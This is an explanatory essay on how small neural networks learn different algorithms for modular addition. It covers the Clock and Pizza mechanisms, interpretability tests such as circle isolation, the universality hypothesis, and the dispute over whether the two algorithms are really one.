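# The different algorithms neural networks learn for one task, and the tools needed to map them

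## What it means for networks to learn different algorithms for one task

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called its weights. A training procedure finds the weights by running examples of a task through the network and changing the weights a little at a time until the outputs are mostly right. Because the procedure checks only the outputs, two networks with the same score can produce them in quite different ways. The subject took its present form when Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small networks to do clock-face addition and found at least two distinct procedures among networks with perfect accuracy. A method that researchers use to explain how one network works may therefore fail on another.

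### Training, hyperparameters and seeds

Training normally starts from random weights. A program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step that way. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

Before training begins, people choose the hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, their width, the step size and how strongly to push the weights towards zero. A random number generator sets other values, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the examples. A single number, the seed, fixes its output. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines an individual model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Changing any of these gives a different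 model, which may or may not work the same way.

In an early experiment, described in *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the initial weights. The four networks picked the right label, out of 1,000, for between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images. It was much harder to establish whether they had also learned the same things.

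### The parts of a small transformer

Much of the later research uses transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but often with only one or two layers. One example is a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so with 12 hours, 8 + 6 = 2. The input for this sum is two tokens, 8 and 6. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, by looking up the token's row in a learned table.

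The embedding is the starting content of the residual stream, a running total that exists at every position of the input. Each later component takes the running total, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If *h* is the stream going into a layer, then

*h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*), and the layer's output is *h′* + MLP(*h′*),

where Attn and MLP are the layer's two kinds of component. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain why this is convenient. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the final stream is just the embedding plus everything the components added, so a researcher can take the total apart and examine each contribution.

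Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head uses the stream to compute a query, a key and a value, each a shorter list of numbers. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the available positions, converts the scores into fractions that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. This is how information about the 8 can reach the position of the 6. Attention also gives the network a fairly direct way to multiply one part of the input by another, which matters for modular addition.

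The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each resulting number and multiplies the results by a second matrix. In the original transformer the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The units between the two matrices are called neurons, and a neuron's value on a given input is its activation. At the end of the network, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible answer. With 12 hours there are 12 logits, and the network's answer is the hour with the highest one.

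### How researchers test what a network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from weights and activations, how a network produces its outputs. Explanations are usually given in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. The best-known example, the induction circuit, continues repeated text, so after A B C A B it predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. A second head, working at the last B, uses that information to find C.

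Researchers test claims about a network's algorithm partly with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some quantity from the network's activations, such as whether a sum passed 12. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, and a powerful enough probe may be doing the calculation itself. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing each with a probe trained on random labels. If the second probe does about as well as the first, researchers can conclude little from the first probe's success.

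The other two tests interfere with the network. In an ablation, researchers remove a component or blank it out, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average, and see whether the behaviour changes. In activation patching they overwrite an activation with one from another input. Suppose the network is computing 8 + 6, and a researcher replaces one head's output with the output the same head gave on 3 + 6. If the answer moves from 2 towards 9, that head carries information about the first number, and the result depends on it. The usual measure of the effect is

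effect = *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run),

where *M* is some score of the output, such as the gap between the logits of two answers.

A large effect is good evidence that a component matters, but a small effect is harder to interpret because another component may be supplying the same information. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers rarely find a circuit that is small and both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

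### Function, algorithm and implementation

To say that two networks do the same task differently, we have to distinguish the task from the method. The standard way to do this comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to current AI systems.

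One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Its function is addition, which has the properties shoppers rely on: the order of the items doesn't change the bill, and a free item adds nothing. Its algorithm, as the course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describe it, is to add the least significant digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. Its implementation is wires and transistors, though toothed wheels could carry out the same steps. A register that reached the same totals by counting up one cent at a time would have the same function but a different algorithm, and the difference would not show on any receipt.

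A neural network's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs. Its algorithm is the sequence of steps that computes the outputs from the inputs, described apart from any particular weights, and its implementation is the weights and activations that carry out those steps. One algorithm can have a vast number of implementations. Li and colleagues note that shuffling the units within a layer, and moving their connections along with them, produces a network that behaves identically. The first layer of their classifier has 96 units, which can be ordered in roughly 10^150 ways. Different weights in two networks are therefore not evidence that the networks use different algorithms.

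Algorithms have no single natural level of detail. Suppose two registers both add digits and carry, but one looks up 7 + 5 in a table while the other counts up from 7. They run the same algorithm if the description covers only digits and carries, but not if it includes how each register adds two digits. The philosophical essay *Marr's Three Levels* criticises Marr's scheme on related grounds, arguing that complex systems typically have many levels of organisation and that a division into three can mislead.

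Whether a language model uses the same circuit for different inputs can depend on the size of the units that make up the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as MLP blocks, with circuits made of single neurons. The component-level circuits for a task were largely the same from one example to the next, but they also overlapped heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Neuron-level circuits were distinct for each task but changed from example to example.

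Trott lists five senses in which circuits in two models might correspond. They may do the same job, sit in similar places, appear at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions in the space of possible weights. These can come apart. Trott examined attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds at each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. The heads emerged at about the same time everywhere, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, while their positions varied considerably more. (The study measured where the heads attend, which does not by itself establish what they do for the model.)

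*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that much of the disagreement over whether networks learn similar algorithms comes from comparing them at different levels of abstraction. That seems right, at least as a warning. A claim that two networks share an algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies the level, and a formal test of sameness also depends on a choice of level.

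### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image. The idea goes back at least to 2015, when Li and colleagues compared four image classifiers. They recorded every unit's activations over the whole validation set and matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, which Li and colleagues called "convergent learning", but each network in a pair also had some features that the other lacked. Agreement was strongest in the first of the five convolutional layers and weakest in the fourth.

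Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned the idea into a research programme. The third of their three "speculative claims" is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors in four different vision architectures but called their evidence anecdotal. They also saw a weakness in the earlier method of correlating activations. A fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same photographs, so their activations could correlate highly even though the features are importantly different.

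Much of the appeal of the hypothesis is that it would save work. Reverse-engineering a circuit takes specialists a long time, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes that progress would be much faster if knowledge transferred between models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds that universality would give researchers stable targets to study. In the best case, Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features, catalogued once and recognised in model after model. In the worst case, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that the 2023 result refutes universality, but points out that if it did, a single large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for the same task.

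The weak form of the universality hypothesis holds that models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, even if they encode them differently. The strong form holds that their internal representations converge too. Barez and colleagues judge the weak form better supported, and report that recent studies have found the similarity measurements used to support the strong form to be fragile. If networks learned two different algorithms for one simple task, that would be some evidence against even the weak form.

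### Algorithmic phase space

Zhong and colleagues borrowed the idea of a phase diagram from physics. A phase diagram of water plots temperature against pressure, with lines separating the regions for ice, liquid and steam. Their diagram for modular addition plots the network's width against its "attention rate", which runs from 0, where the attention weights are all fixed at the same constant, to 1, where attention works normally. Each dot is one trained network. Networks that use an algorithm they call the Pizza are mostly on the low-attention side, and networks that use another, the Clock, are mostly on the high-attention side, with a nearly straight boundary between them.

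The paper uses "algorithmic phase space" to mean the set of algorithms that training can produce for a task, mapped against the conditions that produce them. The term is slightly confusing, because in physics a phase space is the set of all possible states of a system, such as every combination of positions and momenta its particles could have. The paper's map is closer to a phase diagram, and an algorithmic phase is a range of conditions in which networks learn the same algorithm. The analogy is loose, because the paper reports signs of networks that mix the two procedures and notes that behaviour differs across seeds as well as architectures. A region of the map therefore indicates what training tends to produce there.

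Machine learning researchers already used the term "phase transition", usually for a sudden change in performance as the amount of data or the size of a network grows. The transition here does not show up in performance. Every network on the map, on both sides of the boundary, scored 100 per cent on sums held out from training. To find the boundary, the authors derived signatures from the two algorithms they already understood. A signature is a pattern that a test should show if a network uses a given algorithm.

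The map includes only networks whose embeddings arrange the numbers in a circle, as both known procedures require. In the study, 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers met that condition. The paper describes a few other arrangements, including lines and three-dimensional curves, and leaves their analysis to future work. Its abstract calls for "new tools for characterizing the behavior of neural networks across their algorithmic phase space", and its conclusion includes two questions that such tools would have to answer.

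Mapping the different algorithms that networks learn for one task raises two problems. The first is how to find, classify and interpret unfamiliar algorithms systematically when there is no formula from which to derive a signature. The second is how to disentangle several algorithms, or several copies of one, that run in parallel inside a single network. Parallel copies can mislead the basic tests, since ablating one may change very little while the others still supply the answer.

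## The Clock and the Pizza in modular addition

Early in 2023 it looked as though small transformers had one way of doing modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took one network apart in detail. They then checked networks with other seeds, depths and moduli, and found versions of the same algorithm in those that had learned the task. Later that year Zhong and colleagues disabled one part of the architecture, and their networks reached perfect accuracy by what appeared to be a different route. (Some later papers, such as *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two routes are really one algorithm.)

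### The Clock

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Its input was the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and it gave its answer at the equals sign. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs. It began to get the remaining pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

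The algorithm they found works like reading a clock, so Zhong and colleagues named it the Clock. It has three steps.

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. An ordinary clock has *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, so neighbouring hours are 30° apart. A higher frequency spaces neighbouring numbers further round the circle.
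2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, which gives the point (cos *w*(*a*+*b*), sin *w*(*a*+*b*)).
3. The output matrices compare this point with the position of each possible answer *c*. The logit for *c* is

*Q*(Clock) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Measured clockwise from 12, the 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. The logit for 1 is therefore cos 0° = 1. The neighbouring hours, 12 and 2, each get cos 30°, or about 0.87, and 7, directly opposite the 1, gets −1.

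Adding the angles is the difficult part, because the network has the coordinates of the two points and not their angles. To get the coordinates of the sum it needs the school identities

cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,

sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

Every term on the right multiplies a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Adding and rescaling the coordinates can't produce such a product, but attention can, because a head multiplies attention weights by values and both depend on the input. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, each head's attention weight on *a* was very nearly 0.5 plus a multiple of the difference between a wave in *a* and the same wave in *b*. When a head multiplies the *b* part of that weight by a value containing cos *wa*, the result includes cos *wa* cos *wb*.

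Only two of the four heads worked this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two had attention patterns that cancelled each other out, and together they made the embeddings larger. The network used five frequencies, so the MLP had to compute the products for the other three. The paper showed that the MLP's activations contained the right waves but did not explain how the MLP produced them.

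Five frequencies are useful because one cosine barely separates the correct answer from some of the other 112. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. The output matrix adds the five waves, and only the correct answer is at the peak of all of them.

Several results supported the Clock. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form above explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent. Networks trained from four more seeds used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. The paper concludes that, of the networks trained with weight decay (a steady push of the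 weights towards zero), all those that generalised used some variation of the Clock.

### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues used the modulus 59 and began with two one-layer transformers. Model B was a standard transformer. In Model A, they fixed all the attention weights at the same constant, so each head could only add the values from the two positions and could not multiply one number by the other. Both networks learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles.

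They explain Model A with an algorithm they call the Pizza. It starts from the same circle as the Clock, then continues as follows.

1. The network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is the midpoint between them, somewhere inside the circle. By another standard identity its coordinates are cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)).
2. The MLP doubles the midpoint's angle and keeps its distance from the centre, which gives |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · (cos *w*(*a*+*b*), sin *w*(*a*+*b*)).
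3. The output matrices compare the result with each answer's position, as in the Clock. The logit is

*Q*(Pizza) = |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

For 10 + 3, the midpoint between 10 and 3 on the clock face lies in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 15° gives 30°, the position of 1. The sum 6 + 7 also comes to 1. Its midpoint is near the rim at 195°, in the opposite direction, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is again 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two thin opposite slices, which is where the name "Pizza" comes from.

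The extra factor in the logit is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 + 3 it is |cos(30° × 7/2)| = |cos 105°|, or about 0.26. The correct answer therefore has a logit of 0.26, and its neighbours have 0.22. The correct answer's logit is still the highest, but its lead has shrunk from 0.13 to 0.03.

The correct answer has no lead when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7, for example, is the centre of the clock, so the factor is |cos 90°| = 0. Every possible answer then gets a logit of 0, and the algorithm cannot single out the correct one. The midpoints of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9, are also at the centre, although the three sums are 8, 10 and 12. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and get very weak logits.

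The Pizza needs no multiplication because averaging is addition and rescaling, and the MLP can double an angle using absolute values. For any angle *t*, the difference |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| roughly follows cos 2*t*. Both equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45°, −1 at 90° and 1 again at 180°. A similar difference, taken after rotating the axes by 45°, roughly follows sin 2*t*. A ReLU network can compute an absolute value with two neurons, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Trained networks use more neurons than this minimum. In one attention-free network that Zhong and colleagues examined weight by weight, 44 hidden units served a single circle, and their weighted sum closely followed the cosine of the doubled angle.

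Zhong and colleagues prove that if a function is a weighted sum of the sines and cosines of *a* and *b*, and stays the same when *a* and *b* are swapped, it must contain the factor cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2). They therefore define the Pizza by this factor, whatever weights or circuit produce it. Two networks with different circuits can then count as using the same algorithm, at what Marr called the algorithmic level.

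### How the difference came to light

Two observations suggested that Model A was not using the Clock. One was that the gradients of its logits with respect to the embeddings of *a* and *b* were almost identical, while Model B's were not. Each gradient describes how a logit changes when that embedding moves slightly. In the Clock, the two gradients generally differ because the effect of moving *a*'s point depends on where *b*'s is, and vice versa. In the Pizza, only the midpoint matters, so moving either point has the same effect.

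Model A's nearly symmetric gradients rule out the Clock but are weak evidence for the Pizza in particular. With constant attention, nearly everything the MLP receives depends on the sum of the two embeddings, so any algorithm Model A learned would have nearly symmetric gradients.

When *c* is the correct answer, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) is always 1, so the Clock formula gives the same logit for every pair, while the Pizza formula reduces to |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues arranged the correct answer's logit for each of the 3,481 pairs by *a*−*b* and *a*+*b*. Model A's correct logits depended clearly on *a*−*b*, as the Pizza formula predicts, and Model B's did not.

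Each network used several circles at once, which blurred the pattern. To show one circle at a time, "The Clock and the Pizza" finds the principal components of the embedding table, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It keeps two components that together hold one circle, deletes the rest, and leaves every other weight in the network unchanged. This method, called circle isolation, in effect ablates all the circles but one.

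The Pizza formula fitted the isolated circles almost perfectly, explaining 99.2, 99.2 and 99.3 per cent of the variance in all the logits for Model A's three main circles. The Clock formula explained 75.4, 75.6 and 75.4 per cent. It can explain this much despite being wrong because the two formulas share the term cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have blamed noise for the remaining quarter.

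Model B's isolated circles did not fit the Clock formula perfectly either. Their logits were independent of *a*−*b*, as expected, but varied with *a*+*b*, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step, matching the result to an answer, becomes imprecise when the network has only one circle.

### Copies in parallel

With a single circle, Model A answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a*−*b*. With three circles, it reached 91.4 per cent. The circles have different frequencies, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The model runs a copy of the Pizza on each circle and the output matrix adds up the logits, so the other copies can make up for weak logits from one copy. Model B reached 100 per cent with three circles.

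Model A also contained a more specialised remedy. Each of its three main circles had a partner at twice the frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so points that were opposite on the main circle land in the same place on the partner. On a clock, 1 moves to 60° and 7 moves to 420°, which is also 60°. Their midpoint is now on the rim at 60°, as far from the centre as it can be. The output matrices read this point with a minus sign, which turns it round to 240°, the position of 8 on the original clock, and 1 + 7 is 8. The accompanying pizza's logit is

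−cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)) · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

It doesn't need an absolute value, because on the doubled circle the midpoint already lies on the line at angle *w*(*a*+*b*). With these circles isolated, the formula explained 97 to 98 per cent of the variance in the logits. The table gives the correct answer's logit for three sums on a 12-hour clock.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza | Accompanying pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
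| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 | −0.87 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The accompanying pizza is strongest where the main one fails, and counts against the correct answer where the main one is strong. In the finished Model A, removing all three partners lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent, and accuracy with the partners alone was 16.7 per cent. Keeping only the first three circles gave 91.4 per cent, and the paper does not explain why this is lower than the 99.7 per cent left after removing the partners. Removing a circle of this kind had a larger effect in a constant-attention network after 600 passes through the data, where accuracy fell from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners form early to cover the input pairs where the main pizzas are weak, and that weight decay later shrinks their contribution.

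### How the MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by checking the MLP's output on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons perform this step. They trained 151 networks with constant attention on the same task, again with modulus 59, and studied one of them closely.

Nearly every neuron in that network responded to one main frequency. Its input was a wave with some offset angle φ, meaning that the wave was shifted along by that amount, and it contributed to the logits through a second wave with its own offset. The output offset was almost exactly twice the input offset. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, the neurons for one frequency therefore contribute to the logit of *c* a weighted sum of terms like

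ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*wc* + 2φ),

with one term for each neuron. The offsets were spread fairly evenly round the circle. If there were infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over φ from −π to π, and that integral equals exactly ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), the wave that the network needs. With a finite number, each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, the method schools teach before calculus. The estimate was off by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency.

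The integral also confirms the role of absolute values. ReLU(*x*) is half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and the plain *x* part integrates to zero, so only the absolute value contributes. Yip and colleagues also proved upper limits on the error from the weights alone, without running the MLP on all the inputs. The limits are loose, at 48 to 70 per cent, but anything below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something real about the weights. The explanation fit some seeds better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. Among those, the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the combinations of network and frequency.

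When Yip and colleagues fitted the two formulas to the complete logits of their Pizza network, the Clock formula unexpectedly did better, explaining 98 per cent of the variance against 86 per cent. The cause was a smaller wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to −cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)) · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), the same expression as the accompanying pizza. Adding the last column of the table above at 0.4 of its strength would change the Pizza's 0.97, 0.26 and 0 to 0.62, 0.61 and 0.40. The dependence on *a*−*b* mostly disappears and the totals start to resemble the Clock's. When the researchers looked only at the part of the logits that comes from the absolute values, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula 85.

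This is consistent with the finding that accompanying pizzas hardly matter to the final predictions, because a term can change the size of the logits a good deal without changing which answer has the largest logit. Training also differed, since Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2 and Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01. If weight decay removes the doubled frequencies, as Zhong and colleagues conjecture, those frequencies should survive better in Yip and colleagues' networks.

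### Two measures for sorting networks

To sort hundreds of networks without studying each one, Zhong and colleagues turned their first two observations into numbers. Gradient symmetricity is the average, over 100 randomly chosen combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*, of

sim(∂*Q*/∂**E***a*, ∂*Q*/∂**E***b*),

where *Q* is the logit for *c*, **E***a* and **E***b* are the two embeddings, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent.

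Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct logits depend on the difference between the inputs. It is

(average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same *a*−*b*) ÷ (spread of the correct logits among all pairs),

with spread measured by the standard deviation. If *a*−*b* alone determines the logit, as in an ideal Pizza, the top line is 0 and so is the measure. If *a*−*b* makes no difference, the measure is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. According to the paper, Pizzas typically fall between 0 and 0.4, and Clocks between 0.4 and 1.

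When the two measures disagree, *The Clock and the Pizza* uses distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a Pizza, and gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock. The measures rarely conflicted for networks with low distance irrelevance, which nearly always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1. Networks like the one Yip and colleagues studied may be harder to classify. Their doubled frequencies weaken the dependence on *a*−*b*, which should raise distance irrelevance and make a Pizza look more like a Clock.

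### The sweep over attention and width

Models A and B are the two ends of a scale. For the networks in between, Zhong and colleagues replaced each head's attention matrix *M* with

*M′* = α*M* + (1 − α)*J*,

where *J* is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. They trained one-layer networks of width 128 at random attention rates, then one-layer networks at random widths from 32 to 512, and finally networks with two to four layers. Each run used 80 per cent of the pairs for training and lasted 20,000 passes through the data. The authors discarded the minority of runs that did not reach 100 per cent on the remaining pairs.

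The one-layer runs produced the map described earlier, with Pizzas mostly at low attention rates and Clocks mostly at high ones. The boundary slopes because the changeover came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. It is a line fitted by logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups, after splitting the runs at a gradient symmetricity of 98 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.6. The 0.6 threshold is a little awkward because it lies inside the range the paper gives as typical of Clocks.

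"The Clock and the Pizza" proposes that the two algorithms depend on different parts of the network. Attention performs the multiplication that the Clock needs, so strong attention favours the Clock. When attention is weak, the network tends to learn the Pizza, which uses the sums and absolute values that the linear layers and ReLU compute. Widening the network gives the linear layers longer vectors to work with, but each attention weight is still a single number, so a wide network needs stronger attention to learn the Clock.

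If this is right, a wide enough network should learn the Pizza even with normal attention. "The Clock and the Pizza" reports that, after several tries, training at width 1,024 and an attention rate of 1 produced a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, clearly a Pizza by both measures. This is only one network, and the paper does not report how many tries it took, but the boundary was a correct guide to where to look. The explanation has less support than the boundary, because the sweep shows only which algorithm networks tend to learn under which conditions, and no experiment in the paper measures how easily training finds either one.

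The boundary persisted when the researchers replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function, gave the two positions separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. Networks without attention behaved very differently depending on whether they added the two embeddings or placed them side by side. Those that placed them side by side mostly had high distance irrelevance and were more often non-circular. When the researchers isolated the circles in a circular network of this kind, the logits were similar to a Clock's but not the same, and they left the difference for future work. Training time also mattered, since in one run with full attention a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

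Zhong and colleagues also suggest that a single network could mix the two algorithms by running the Clock on some of its circles and the Pizza on others.

### The networks left off the map

The map leaves out the roughly two thirds of one-layer transformers whose embeddings were not circular. Circular embeddings were rarer in deeper networks, appearing in 9.95 per cent of those with two layers, 11.55 per cent with three and 6.08 per cent with four. "The Clock and the Pizza" does not assign an algorithm to the networks without circular embeddings.

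The circularity test finds the single-frequency wave that best fits each of the first four principal components of the embeddings. The score is the average share of each component's variation that its wave explains, and a network counts as circular if it scores at least 99.5 per cent. Models A and B both scored about 99.8 per cent. Non-circular networks also appeared at low attention rates.

Of the two thirds of one-layer networks that fail the test, some may be ordinary Clocks or Pizzas with untidy embeddings, and others may do something else. The paper's results cannot distinguish the two groups. The threshold is strict, and a network that contains circles can still fail. If two circles are about equally large, a principal component can mix waves from both, and no single wave will fit it well. The paper defines non-circular embeddings as those that form no circle on any plane, but its score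 covers only four directions.

Later descriptions often leave this out, partly because the study's main text describes the embeddings of Models A and B as usually circular and the percentages appear only in the appendices. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) credits the 2023 study with showing that transformers solve modular addition "by forming circular structures in the embedding space". *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" and cites the study among its evidence.

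### What carried over from the Clock to the Pizza

Circular embeddings were the first sign of the Clock, but they can't distinguish it from the Pizza, because both algorithms start from the same circle, with the same formula. Looking for waves in the weights is still a good way to find which frequencies a network uses, and Yip and colleagues relied on it throughout their analysis of the Pizza. However, it doesn't show what the network does with those frequencies.

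Networks that use the Pizza can also pass some of the other tests for the Clock. Nanda and colleagues took a 95 per cent fit to the Clock formula as evidence that their network used the Clock. The network that Yip and colleagues studied fits the same formula at 98 per cent, although its attention is constant and its MLP runs the Pizza. Removing the key frequencies should ruin the performance of either kind of network, because both algorithms depend on them. A researcher who knew only about the Clock could have run these tests on a Pizza network and mistaken it for a Clock.

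The tests that separated the algorithms examined how the network combines its two inputs, either by comparing the inputs' gradients or by tracking the correct logit as *a*−*b* changed. Zhong and colleagues could interpret the results because they had a formula for each algorithm. Their clearest test, circle isolation, also requires a network that contains circles, and most of the networks they trained did not meet their criterion for having them.

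## Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of one general procedure, built from the same kind of neuron. In December 2025, many of the same researchers made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that networks with constant and normal attention use the same algorithm, and that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. The evidence for a shared general procedure is good, but it doesn't settle the stronger claim, because two networks can follow the same procedure and still carry out one of its steps differently.

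### Neurons with one wave in each input

The argument rests on a formula for individual neurons, which McCracken and colleagues call the simple neuron model. Before the ReLU, a simple neuron's value is

cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂).

This is the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency but possibly different offset angles. The neuron contributes to the logit of *c* through a third wave, cos(*wc* + φ₁ + φ₂), whose offset is the sum of the other two. The neurons Yip and colleagues found in their Pizza network fit this description, with φ₁ = φ₂.

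If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, the neurons would receive waves in *a*+*b* instead. McCracken and colleagues looked for both kinds of wave in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, across a range of learning rates and weight decays. In the first layer of neurons, the simple formula fitted very well in every architecture, including transformers with normal attention. They could usually replace neurons with the fitted waves without lowering accuracy. Waves in *a*+*b* appeared in the later layers of deeper transformers. Attention therefore seems to do less of the multiplication than the Clock requires. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' own analysis, in which attention computed the products for only two of the five frequencies.

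To compare neurons with different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues renumber the inputs, a step they call remapping. Suppose a neuron on a 12-hour clock has frequency 5. Each hour moves 150° round the circle, so the order round the circle is 12, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on, in steps of five hours. Renumbering the hours in this order turns the neuron's wave into one with frequency 1. After remapping, example neurons from an MLP, a Pizza network and a Clock network had much the same shape.

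### The approximate remainder theorem

The general procedure takes its name from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Dividing a number from 0 to 90 by 7 and by 13 gives a pair of remainders that no other number in the range shares, because 7 × 13 = 91 and 7 and 13 have no common factor greater than 1. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by doing two smaller additions, modulo 7 and modulo 13, and finding the one answer that fits both. Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by the same divisor form a coset.

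McCracken and colleagues expected networks to do this when the modulus had factors. Instead, networks often learned one frequency that divided the modulus and several that did not, and neurons behaved alike whether or not their frequency divided it. With modulus 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, so a neuron with that frequency responds identically to 0, 6 and 12, which belong to one coset. With modulus 67, each of these numbers is about 5.4° from the next on the circle, so the neuron's responses to them are similar but not identical.

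An approximate coset is a run of numbers that are neighbours in this sense. It consists of

*c* − *k*₁*d*, …, *c* − *d*, *c*, *c* + *d*, …, *c* + *k*₂*d*,

where *d* is the step between neighbours (6 in the last example, and 5 on the clock above).

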